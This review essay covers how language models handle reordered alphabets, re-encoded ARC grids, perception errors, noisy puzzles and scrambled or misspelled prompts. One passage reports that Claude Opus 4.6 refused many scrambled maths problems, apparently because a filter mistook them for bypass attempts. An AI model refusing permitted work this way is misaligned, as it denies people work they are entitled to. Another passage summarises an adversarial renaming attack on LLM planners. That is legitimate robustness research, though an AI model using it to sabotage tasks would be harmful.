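In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. They argued that a reordered alphabet requires the solver to count to find each letter's position in a list, and that language models count badly, so a model could fail even if it reasons well by analogy.

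To test this, researchers let GPT-4 write and run code. The model usually wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, though nobody had told it to use code or look at positions. In one problem, q a h v became q a h m. The program converted these strings to 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, and GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two places.

When it could run code, GPT-4 did about as well as people recruited online. The published version of the reply (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) added several checks. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without code, and the version that could run code solved 22.5% when the prompt told it not to run any, so the improvement came from running code. Reasoning step by step in words helped, but less than code. When asked for the distance between two letters at most two places apart, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, worse than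 guessing at random within that range.

Webb and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 had memorised Hodel and West's published problems. When it could use code, GPT-4 did about as well on problems with a newly shuffled alphabet as on the published ones. Without code, an older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before the problems were published, did about as badly as the newer one.

The average score conceals large differences between the operations. These are the numbers of problems that GPT-4 solved with code in the 2024 experiment, out of ten of each kind, worked out from the errors that Webb and colleagues list:

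| Operation | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Repair the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |

The results for extending a sequence support the counting explanation. In the nine failures with a step of two, GPT-4 didn't use code to measure the step and wrongly assumed it was one. It did measure the step in the only problem it got right.

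Counting doesn't explain GPT-4's results on the repair problems. It had code available and still gave the expected answer to none of the 20. But 16 of its answers followed another valid rule, such as putting a particular letter in a particular place. Whether these count as failures depends on how strictly we require the rule that people prefer.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting argument in the later version of their study. They point out that solving a problem with a step of one requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that b is the 6th letter and p the 21st. In a separate check, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time, even for letters out of their usual place. It still did much worse than people on the simplest analogies, all of which used steps of one.

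This objection is strong for steps of one but weak for steps of two, where some counting is hard to avoid. Even for steps of one it isn't conclusive, because naming the letter after k is easier than noticing, without being asked, that the change from k to w is a step along the alphabet.

Besides counting for the model, the code turned an unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers, which are among the most familiar sequences in any training data, and this may also have helped. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them in familiar terms. That is a fair defence of the reasoning done by GPT-4 and the code together, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 needed help with counting or needed familiar symbols. A tool that only answered questions such as "which letter comes two places after v?" would separate the two, because it would count without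 supplying any numbers.

The human benchmark is also lower than it sounds. Online workers in the experiment by Webb and colleagues solved 51.5% of the problems with a step of two, whereas Hodel and West's students had done well on the same problems. GPT-4 matched the workers, but the 2024 experiment sampled only 60 problems per step size, which leaves a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

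The reply shows that GPT-4's low scores were poor evidence that it couldn't find the rules. When GPT-4 was given a way to handle positions, it found most of the rules and accurately explained its correct answers. The reply doesn't show that GPT-4 could reason reliably in an unfamiliar order without that help.

### Reasoning models on the same alphabet

Newer models have made part of this dispute obsolete. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 600 problems at each step size from the set that Webb and colleagues had used. The test settings they describe don't include code execution. The table gives the percentage solved:

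| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Long and colleagues didn't test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so we can't tell how much accuracy most of them lost with the new order. GPT-5.4 still scored about 99% with a step of one and 97% with a step of two, so it can have lost at most about one point and three points, respectively. A model can evidently handle an unfamiliar order without using code to convert it to numbers.

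The amount of reasoning a model does also affects its score. With a step of one, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% at low effort, ten points below its high-effort score. Earlier models had to answer immediately in most of these experiments, so some of their failures may have occurred because they couldn't reason first.

Repairing a sequence was again the main weakness. With a step of two, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of these problems, GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Qwen3.8-27B solved 3%. Take a problem of this kind from Hodel and West:

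```
x l w r t -> x l w f t
t j p h g -> ?
```

Taking every second letter of the reordered alphabet gives x l w f t, so the r was a mistake. Correcting the second string in the same way gives t j q h g. But the demonstration also fits the rule "put an f in fourth place", which gives t j p f g. Long and colleagues counted only the expected answer as correct and didn't sort the errors by type, so a score of 3% could mean that a model failed to find any rule or that it usually chose the literal rule.

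The problems and the alphabet have been public since 2023, so models released in 2026 could have trained on them. Webb and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling a new alphabet. Running the same check on GPT-5.4 would take little effort and make its score much more convincing.

### ARC puzzles in arbitrary tokens

The values in an ARC grid are only labels for colours, so any ten distinct tokens should work as well as the digits 0 to 9. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, tested this on 800 ARC puzzles with the same version of GPT-3 as in the letter-string dispute. They replaced each digit throughout a puzzle with a random token from the model's vocabulary. In one example, 8 becomes "falls", 6 becomes "+#" and 9 becomes "Chev".

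GPT-3 solved 85 puzzles with digits and an average of 44 across five sets of random tokens. The model could find some patterns in symbols that it had never seen together, since no text on the internet is likely to contain an ARC puzzle written in "falls" and "Chev". But about half of its successes with digits depended in some way on the digits themselves.

GPT-3 may have seen some of the puzzles in training, in digit form, and new tokens would make them harder to recognise. To avoid this, Mirchandani and colleagues also generated new sequence puzzles with operations such as reversing, shifting and swapping. With new tokens, GPT-3's accuracy on these fell from 75% to 58%, a relative drop of 23%, compared with one of 48% on ARC. Memorised puzzles may have inflated the ARC score, which would explain the larger drop there, but ARC puzzles are also longer and harder, which could magnify any weakness.

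Memorisation can't explain the drop on the newly generated puzzles. A more likely cause is that training data contains many lists and tables of digits, so models get far more training in copying and rearranging digits than arbitrary fragments of text. This would make GPT-3 less reliable at applying a rule to random tokens, even if it found the rule just as often.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 solved only about one puzzle in ten even with digits. On the Digit Matrices, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored almost as well with symbols as with digits. Each matrix has only nine cells, so a small loss of reliability per symbol would lower scores far less there than in an ARC grid with hundreds of cells.

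### The same rule on a larger grid

A puzzle can also keep its rule and its symbols while the grid changes size. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on puzzles from programs that each generate endless variations on one ARC-style rule. They trained one version of each model only on grids up to 15 by 15 and another only on grids larger than 16 by 16. They then tested both versions on new puzzles in both size ranges, using rules from training.

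The table gives the percentage of grids that were right in every cell:

| Model | Training grids | Tested on small grids | Tested on large grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Small | 68.5 | 24.3 |
| | Large | 51.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Small | 53.1 | 12.7 |
| | Large | 36.4 | 42.4 |
| T5Gemma | Small | 64.4 | 5.9 |
| | Large | 45.0 | 33.9 |

Differences across a row reflect both what the model has practised and the size of the grid, because a larger grid is harder to get right regardless of practice. If a model got each cell right 99.8% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 64% of 15-by-15 grids correctly but only 16% of 30-by-30 grids.

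Within each column, the test is the same and only the training differs. On large grids, versions trained on small grids scored 28 to 41 points lower than those trained on large ones. On small grids, versions trained on large grids scored 17 to 19 points lower than those trained on small ones. Every model therefore scored lower when it had trained on the other grid size, in both directions. This includes T5Gemma. Its version trained on large grids scored higher on small grids than on large ones, but still lower on small grids than the version trained on them.

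All these models were trained 50 times on each rule they were tested on. If they had learned the rules in a form that applies to any grid, the size of the training grids should have made little difference. It did make a difference, so what they learned was tied at least partly to the sizes they had seen, although they may have learned the rule and failed to keep track of positions in longer text.

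The answer format also affected accuracy. When the models wrote a program that produced the output grid instead of writing the grid directly, Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 59.0% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 44.3% to 52.3%. The researchers tuned and trained the models separately for each format, so the gain doesn't prove that the models already knew the rules, but it does show that a low score on output grids can understate the range of rules a model can learn.

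All three models did poorly on rules outside the training set, never scoring above 3.5% on the original ARC evaluation puzzles. Those puzzles are also harder, and Nishat and colleagues do not treat any of these failures as proof that the models lack abstract reasoning. The models are tiny by current standards, with the largest using 2.7 billion parameters at a time, so the results are better evidence about how such skills develop in training than about the leading systems.

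### Names chosen to cause failure

The experiments described so far used new symbols picked at random or by simple design. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the most harmful ones. They used planning problems, such as finding a key and unlocking a door, in which the prompt states the rules and the model has to produce a valid series of actions, so the problems test rule application but not rule induction. They trained a small language model by trial and error to invent new names for the actions and objects, rewarding it whenever the names made another model's plan fail. They confirmed with a conventional solver that every renamed problem still had a solution.

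On the door problem, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83% of the time with the original names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the adversarial names. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rates were 93%, 57% and 16%. The adversarial names cut both models' success rates by more than 70% in relative terms, but random words lowered R1's rate much less. The adversarial results show how badly a model can do when someone is trying to mislead it, but they are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar names in general.

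Obadinma and Zhu also asked R1 to work out what the adversarial names meant in a simpler problem, where the model had to reach a particular object. R1 recovered most of the original meanings, even for the sets of names it had failed on, and planned well once its own translations replaced the adversarial names. It could undo the renaming as a separate task, but often failed to do so while planning.

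## Does the failure lie in reading the input or in finding the rule?

A perturbation can cause a model to misread the grids, fail to find the rule, or make a mistake when applying the rule to write the answer. Exact-match accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to find the rule.

### How a grid becomes a line of text

Here is a small grid with a vertical line in it, followed by the same grid as text, with a slash for each row break:

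```
0 0 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 0    ->    0 0 3 0 0 / 0 0 3 0 0 / 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 0
```

The 3s are adjacent on the grid but a full row apart in the text, so to detect the line, the model has to identify that the third number in every row is a 3.

Replacing one cell leaves all the others where they were. Skipping a cell does more damage, especially if the text has no row breaks:

```
One cell replaced    One cell skipped,    One cell skipped,
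                     with row breaks      no row breaks

0 0 3 0 0            0 0 3 0 0            0 0 3 0 0
0 0 7 0 0            0 3 0 0              0 3 0 0 0
0 0 3 0 0            0 0 3 0 0            0 3 0 0
```

The ARC noise experiment replaced cells and never deleted any, so shifts like these would come from the model losing its place.

Tokenisation can make the problem worse. If a tokeniser groups digits in threes, the row 300471 becomes 300 and 471. Changing the second cell to 8 replaces the token 300 with 380, a different item in the model's vocabulary. Dropping the first cell regroups the whole row as 004 and 71. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes an ARC system with a reduced token set that avoids this grouping. Putting commas or spaces between the digits usually prevents it too.

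### Enlarged puzzles

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (December 2024), Mikel Bober-Irizar (anokas) tested the effect of puzzle size. He enlarged some ARC puzzles by turning each cell into a 2-by-2 block, so the picture looked the same but had four times as many cells. Of 39 puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved at normal size, it solved only 8 when they were enlarged.

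Luck in choosing the puzzles can't explain this. The 39 puzzles are the ones o1-mini solved again when Bober-Irizar retested it on 57 it had already solved, a repeat rate of 68%. Another run at normal size should have solved at least 68% of the 39, or about 27.

Small slips could also explain the fall, because they add up on larger grids. If o1-mini always found the rule and completed 68% of normal grids without a slip, it would complete $0.68^4 \approx 21\%$ of grids four times the size, which is 8 out of 39. The match with the actual result is partly a coincidence, because the 39 puzzles were probably easier than the 57. But the calculation shows that accuracy could fall this much even if the model always found the rule. Despite the title of the post, the test also doesn't separate errors in reading the input from errors in writing the output, and Bober-Irizar allows for both explanations.

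He also sorted ARC results by the total number of cells in the demonstrations. Models before OpenAI's o3 did poorly above 512 cells, while o3 could handle perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,024, so a model that becomes able to handle that size can score much higher without getting better at finding rules. People's success rates didn't depend on size.

In several of its failures, o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or wrote a grid of the wrong size. Bober-Irizar's earlier paper with Soumya Banerjee, *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), scored the size of the answer separately. That helps detect writing errors, although a wrong rule can also produce a grid of the wrong size.

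These results no longer describe the leading models, which solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, though no one appears to have repeated the enlargement test on them. Grid size still matters for small models, which lost accuracy on unfamiliar sizes in experiments by Nishat and colleagues.

### The same grids in different encodings

In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) tested how well models read the input, separately from finding the rule. They asked a model, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe one input grid from each of five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without solving the puzzle.

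They compared nine encodings of the same grids. Four were text: rows of digits without spaces, columns of digits without spaces, rows of digits with spaces, and nested lists with commas and brackets. The other five were images. Four of these had cells 14, 15, 16 or 17 pixels wide, and the fifth was scaled to suit the model's 768-pixel tiles. The images had coordinates such as B2 printed in the coloured cells.

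The score starts at 100 and falls for every cell that the description misses or wrongly adds:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \sum_f w_f \times \frac{\text{cells missed} + \text{cells wrongly added}}{\text{cells in feature } f}$$

A feature might be a single dot or a dividing line. Human experts set each feature's weight $w_f$ by how much it matters for solving the puzzle. A description with many invented cells can score below zero.

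For one puzzle, number 13e47133, the researchers also had the model write instructions for solving it and then follow them. They measured the share of cells that matched the correct answer:

| Encoding | Reading score, average of five puzzles | Reading score, puzzle 13e47133 | Median share of matching cells, same puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested lists | 86.0 | 100.0 | 0.54 |
| Columns, no spaces | 78.3 | 70.0 | 0.47 |
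| Rows with spaces | 73.5 | 87.3 | – |
| Rows, no spaces | 70.6 | 60.6 | 0.52 |
| Image, 16-pixel cells | 42.7 | 45.7 | 0.42 |

The model's reading errors varied with the input format. It placed one dot a column too far to the right when given rows, and placed others a row too high when given columns. Each time, it had the right line of text but the wrong position within the line. With images, it sometimes described a single cell as a 2-by-2 block. Image models cut a picture into square patches, and small cells can share a patch. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) also found that models read cells less accurately when the cells crossed more patch boundaries.

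The ranking of the encodings is less certain because nested lists lead columns by only eight points, and scores on a single puzzle can vary much more than that between runs. Wen and colleagues ran an extra setting, with 24-pixel cells, twice, and its scores on one puzzle were −33 and 45.

Combining rows, columns, nested lists and an image raised the median match to 0.69. Wen and colleagues conclude that reading errors carry through to the answer, and the poor result for images fits that. But the model read the first grid perfectly from nested lists, and its answers were hardly better than with unspaced rows, where it had misread a dot. It may have misread the more crowded test grids, or read them correctly and gone wrong afterwards.

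Models can also do better with an image than with text. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. When the model got the 64-by-64 screen as integers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. When it got the screen as an image, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. He ran each version only once, so the result is illustrative.

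### Describing each picture before solving the puzzle

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that the failure lies in reading the input. It argues that vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, fail ARC-style puzzles mainly because they misperceive the pictures.

The method has two stages. A model first describes each picture in words, seeing only one picture at a time so that it can't compare them and hint at the rule. A model then receives all the pictures together with the descriptions and solves the puzzle. In the baseline, the model gets only the pictures.

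The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC has small ARC-style grids. Bongard-LOGO shows drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it, and the solver must classify new ones. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up. GPT-4o attempted the first two sets, and LLaVA-1.5, a weaker open model, attempted ACRE.

The researchers also read through the models' reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to one of four steps: perceiving the demonstrations, inferring the rule, perceiving the test input, or applying the rule. The table combines these into reading errors and reasoning errors, with the change from the baseline to the two-stage method:

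| Puzzles | Success rate | Sample size | Reading errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 8.1% → 20.1% | 50 | 39 → 24 | 5 → 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 62.0% → 73.0% | 100 | 32 → 13 | 6 → 14 |
| ACRE | 22.0% → 34.5% | 50 | 32 → 25 | 6 → 7 |

Better descriptions helped even more. When GPT-4o described the ACRE pictures and LLaVA-1.5 solved the puzzles, the success rate rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o achieved alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had good descriptions of the pictures.

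Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to perception, but this figure depends on their choice to assign each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. If a model misread a picture and couldn't have found the rule anyway, they counted only a reading failure. Across the three samples, the descriptions removed 41 reading errors but produced only 24 more correct answers. Reasoning errors rose by 17, because the models still couldn't find the rule in some of the tasks they had previously misread.

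Models newer than GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 also have trouble with pictures of grids. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to copy 15-by-15 grids without using code. It got 90.6% of the cells right with pictures of text symbols and about 65% with pictures of filled squares.

Most of the noise experiments used text, where the difficulty is different. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested whether models could identify what was in one marked cell of a grid. Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly 27.5% of the time when a second grid showed the position of the mark, and 85.8% when the mark was next to the cell itself. The model could read a cell but had trouble lining up two grids. An ARC solver has to line up every input grid with its output, and a solver that compares noisy copies of a grid has to line up several grids.

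### Finding the rule and still getting the grid wrong

Asking models for the rule as well as the grid helps separate the later stages. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), using 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside". They judged the models' rules by hand.

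o3 got 77.1% of the answers right with text grids but 5.6% with pictures, or 29.2% with pictures if it could run code. With pictures and code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so it often found the rule but failed to produce the grid. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles and got 5.8% of the grids right. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as wrong grid dimensions or misplaced objects, in 49% of o3's responses and 77% of Gemini's.

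Newer models also make mistakes with rules they can state. In *PotARCin* (2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to write each ARC rule as a program and to use the rule in other ways, such as judging whether a pair of grids followed it. Models that had written a correct program still gave some answers that contradicted it. But each request used a fresh prompt, so a model might have misread the demonstrations or settled on a different rule the second time, rather than misapplied the one it had written.

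Another approach is to test the same rule on many inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new text puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model they tested, solved at least one test input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

A solver that had the right rule and made no mistakes would solve all ten test inputs. Qwen must therefore have had a rule that only worked for some inputs, or have read and written the grids unreliably. If the researchers had tested only one input per puzzle, many of these puzzles would have counted as solved and others as failed, depending on which input they picked.

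### Is choosing the objects part of finding the rule?

All of this assumes that a solver reads first and reasons afterwards. One objection is that a solver can't always tell what is in a grid until it has some idea of the rule. Take this invented input:

```
2 2 0 0
2 3 0 0
0 0 3 0
```

The grid contains one object if touching cells of any colour belong together, including cells that touch only at a corner. If each object must have a single colour, the grid contains two objects, or three if cells that touch only at a corner are separate. The grid alone doesn't determine which count is right. If both 3s move together in the output, that favours two objects, but a solver who compares the input with the output is already looking for the rule.

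The objection applies to both main studies of how models read the input. Wang and colleagues prompted the describing model to identify objects, colours and shapes. Because the model described one picture at a time, its descriptions could not reveal what the pictures had in common, but a good choice of objects still narrows the search for a rule. Some of the improvement they credit to perception may therefore come from reasoning. They acknowledge that the steps depend on each other, since an early error causes later ones.

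Wen and colleagues' experts weighted features by their importance to the solution, so they had to know the solution to define what counted as reading the input well. In one puzzle, a model had to repair a hole in a symmetrical mosaic. It earned points for locating the hole and a bonus for noticing the symmetry, which is a large part of the rule.

Reading can reasonably be defined more narrowly, to cover only tasks that require no decision about objects, such as copying a grid, giving its size or naming the value in row 4, column 7. Models fail at these tasks too, as the copying and marked-cell tests show, so some failures begin before any search for a rule.

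Banwait makes a similar distinction in his software for ARC-AGI-3. The software computes facts such as which cells are connected and which shapes enclose others, and presents them to the model as certain. It presents each object's role, such as which one the player controls, as a guess for the model to test. On 23 games not used to develop the software, it always got the geometry right, but its guesses about roles were right only 6% to 50% of the time.

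Some evidence also comes from the internal activity of one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Mondorf and colleagues measured how closely this activity grouped puzzles of the same kind. Early layers grouped them mainly by layout and later layers mainly by operation, such as recolouring or moving. But the two groupings overlap considerably. At the layer where grouping by operation was strongest, it scored 73.4%, while grouping by layout scored 62.5% (chance is 50%). The researchers haven't shown that the model uses these groupings to solve the puzzles.

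The three stages are therefore most useful if reading covers only values and positions, and finding the rule includes grouping cells into objects. Perception would then probably explain less than 80% of the failures that Wang and colleagues examined, because they counted failures to identify objects as perception errors.

### Where noise could do its damage

In the ARC noise experiment, GPT-4o could have failed at any stage. Stray values break up uniform rows, which might make columns harder to track. They could also split a block of colour into pieces, so that the model looked for a rule about the wrong objects. Or the model could have found the rule and then copied some noise into its answer. Khandalkar and colleagues scored only the final grid, so their results cannot show which of these failures occurred. A model's stated rule can also mislead. Beger and colleagues point out that a rule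 based on a misread picture can look like a deliberate shortcut.

The list function experiments are better evidence about finding rules. The lists are short, and software ran the model's program to produce the answers, so mistakes in writing out a long grid couldn't lower the score. The cipher tasks also used programs, but tokenisers often merge several letters of a word into one token, which makes the individual letters harder to read.

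Two extra tests would help show why a model fails a noisy grid puzzle. An experimenter could ask the model to copy a noisy demonstration, which tests whether it can read the input. The experimenter could also state the rule and ask the model to apply it, with the noisy demonstrations still in the prompt, which tests whether it can apply the rule and write out the answer. If the model passed both tests but still failed the original puzzle, the most likely cause would be that noise stopped it from finding the rule.

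## How do irrelevant, uncertain or misspelled inputs affect reasoning models?

Because reasoning models don't have to answer immediately, they have a chance to discard irrelevant details, weigh uncertain values and correct misspellings. Their success varies widely between experiments. On matrix puzzles, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, while GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average when researchers scrambled the text of mathematics problems.

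Of the experiments below, only the matrix puzzles test abstract reasoning directly. The others, most of them from 2026, used mathematics, reading and agent tasks (in which a model works through many steps with software tools), so they are only indirect evidence.

### Matrix puzzles with random and uncertain values

Camposampiero and colleagues gave o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 text versions of puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices. In the standard set, called I-RAVEN, the model receives the exact value of every attribute, such as a shape's size or colour. To imitate a solver with imperfect vision, the researchers added confounding attributes with random values and spread the probability of each true attribute over several values.

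For comparison, they tested ARLC, a neuro-symbolic solver that combines machine learning with explicit rules and works out how probable each rule is. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

| Solver | I-RAVEN | Harder version with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.6 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.6 | 23.2 |
| ARLC | 98.6 | 88.0 |

Each puzzle has eight answer choices, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. If the models guessed whenever they couldn't solve a puzzle, o3-mini solved about 5% of the harder ones and R1 about 12%.

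These drops can't be attributed to uncertainty alone, because the harder puzzles, from a set called I-RAVEN-X, also have longer rules and a wider range of values. Either change could lower accuracy even if every value were certain. The totals don't show how much each change contributed.

ARLC's score does show that most of the puzzles still had an answer that a solver could find. An invented example shows why uncertain values need not hide a rule. Suppose a row contains 3, 4, 5, and each cell gives the true value a probability of 80% and each neighbouring value 10%. The chance that the three values rise by one each time is

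$$0.8^3 + 2(0.1)^3 = 51.4\%$$

The chance that all three are equal is $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.8\%$, because 4 is the only value possible in all three cells. One row therefore favours the rising rule by 64 to 1, and two such rows favour it by more than 4,000 to 1.

Random attributes are also easy to dismiss in principle. If a confounding attribute takes random values from 0 to 9, the third value will equal the sum of the first two in both complete rows of three by chance about once in 330 puzzles. With values from 0 to 999, this happens about once in four million. A wider range therefore makes irrelevant attributes easier for an ideal solver to recognise, although the larger numbers may be harder for a language model to handle.

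ARLC already had state-of-the-art results on I-RAVEN, so its lead over two general-purpose models on a related dataset is unsurprising. The comparison also has no human baseline. Still, missing evidence can't explain most of the models' losses.

On the harder puzzles, o3-mini used 3.4 times as many reasoning tokens. The extra reasoning didn't keep its accuracy from falling, but longer puzzles need more reasoning anyway, so we can't conclude that it did harm. R1 also isn't equally fragile on every task. Its overall accuracy on Atbash ciphers didn't change when one in ten demonstrations was wrong. Both models date from January 2025, and the results may not hold for current ones.

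### Scrambled mathematics problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Some transformations reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word, some interleave two problems, some give ordinary words new names, and others write the text along a path through a grid.

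Here is an invented message, "ADD 7 AND 15", in two of the grid formats, with dots for spaces:

```
Horizontal snake     Vertical snake

ADD.                 A.A5
NA.7                 D7N1
D.15                 D.D.
```

In the horizontal version, the text runs right along the first row, left along the second and right along the third. In the vertical version, it runs down the first column, up the second, and so on. A program can reverse every transformation exactly. The prompt explained the rule for all but one of them, which inserts "not not" before some words. The model had to recover the original problem and then solve it.

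On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open models lost far more, including Qwen3-30B (47%) and Nemotron-7B (53%). Qwen3-30B solved no problems when the letters of two problems alternated.

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its restrictions. Refusals count as wrong answers, so this score doesn't show whether Claude could have solved the problems.

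Scores depended a good deal on the direction of the text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%. The vertical version of the small example above splits the digits of 15 across different lines, while the horizontal version keeps them together. The same difficulty arises with columns in ARC grids.

The score depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't show whether a model failed to decode the text, failed to solve the problem or ran out of tokens. The models could write at most 32,000 tokens, and an answer that reached the limit counted as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on problems whose text ran around the edge of a rectangle, and it solved none of them. Because that average is close to the limit, many of its attempts probably ended before it gave an answer.

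### Misspelled prompts

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* compared three kinds of noise in ordinary prompts: hitting a neighbouring key ("expkains"), swapping two adjacent letters ("meltde") and adding filler words such as "um". In the main test, the noise affected 10% of the words. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physical problems (PIQA), choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

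Typing errors lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K far more than filler did. The model scored 84.5% with clean text, 84.0% with filler, 70.6% with wrong-key typos and 56.9% with swapped letters. In *ArithmAttack*, Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on mathematics problems with noise that neither added nor deleted words. All eight lost accuracy, and the losses were larger at higher noise levels.

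One explanation is that tokenisation often breaks a misspelled word into rare fragments, which received a disproportionate share of the models' attention. But fragments do not always lower accuracy much. Errors typical of text-scanning software broke up words even more, yet Llama-3.3-70B still solved 91% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 95% for clean text and 79% for swapped letters.

Some of the errors change the question. If a swap turns 42 pens into 24 pens, a model that correctly solves the printed problem will be marked wrong. On GSM8K problems they had solved without noise, four open models failed 77% of the time when a swap affected a number and 33% of the time when it didn't. Since the models still failed often when the numbers were intact, changed numbers explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

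This also limits what the study can show about reasoning. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning was intact because accuracy returned to its clean level when they restored the original tokens. But restoring all the original tokens recreates the clean prompt, so accuracy would have recovered whatever the typing errors had disrupted.

### Why two tests of GPT-5.4 seem to disagree

The typing-error study also tested GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and with it set to high. The two settings did about equally well on clean text. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompts contained errors:

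| Task | Wrong keys, reasoning off | Wrong keys, reasoning on | Swapped letters, reasoning off | Swapped letters, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −11 | −19 | −1 | −3 |
| PIQA | −16 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| HellaSwag | −6 | −23 | +3 | −8 |
| GSM8K | −4 | −9 | −15 | −23 |
| Average | −9.3 | −14.7 | −5.0 | −8.7 |

With wrong keys, GPT-5.4 lost more with reasoning on than with it off, and more than GPT-4o, which lost 8.0 points. This study differs in nearly every respect from the one in which GPT-5.4 lost 3% on scrambled AIME problems, which may explain why the two results look hard to reconcile.

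The most important difference is probably the type of corruption. Golikov and colleagues' transformations keep all the information, and the prompt explains how to recover it, so a model that reasons carefully can undo them. Typing errors come without warning, and some can't be undone by any amount of reasoning, such as when 42 becomes 24.

The tasks also require different kinds of work. Solving an AIME problem takes long, exact reasoning, and decoding the text is similar work. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four endings. Examining every odd spelling might lead it to reject the obvious choice, although the study doesn't test this by analyzing GPT-5.4's reasoning.

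The typing-error study tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions per task, so its results are also uncertain. The average drop was 5.5 points larger with reasoning on, but the margin of error is about ±7 points if we treat the samples as independent. Using the same questions in both settings should narrow that margin, but the study doesn't report how many individual answers changed. Most of the difference comes from HellaSwag. On the other three tasks, the average gap is less than two points, and on PIQA the drop was smaller with reasoning on.

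Golikov and colleagues used only 60 different problems, but they sampled eight answers from GPT-5.4 to each version of each problem, for a total of 6,240 answers across the 13 transformations. Repeated answers to the same problem are not independent evidence, however.

Finally, a model that can't make sense of a prompt will still get about half of the yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the HellaSwag questions right by guessing, but almost none of the AIME problems. Correcting for guessing increases GPT-5.4's 23-point fall on HellaSwag to about 31 points. This makes the contrast with AIME larger, so the difference in answer formats can't explain it.

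The findings also don't directly contradict each other about the value of reasoning. Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 only at its highest reasoning setting, so their results don't show how it would have done at lower settings.

### Irrelevant documents and look-alike text

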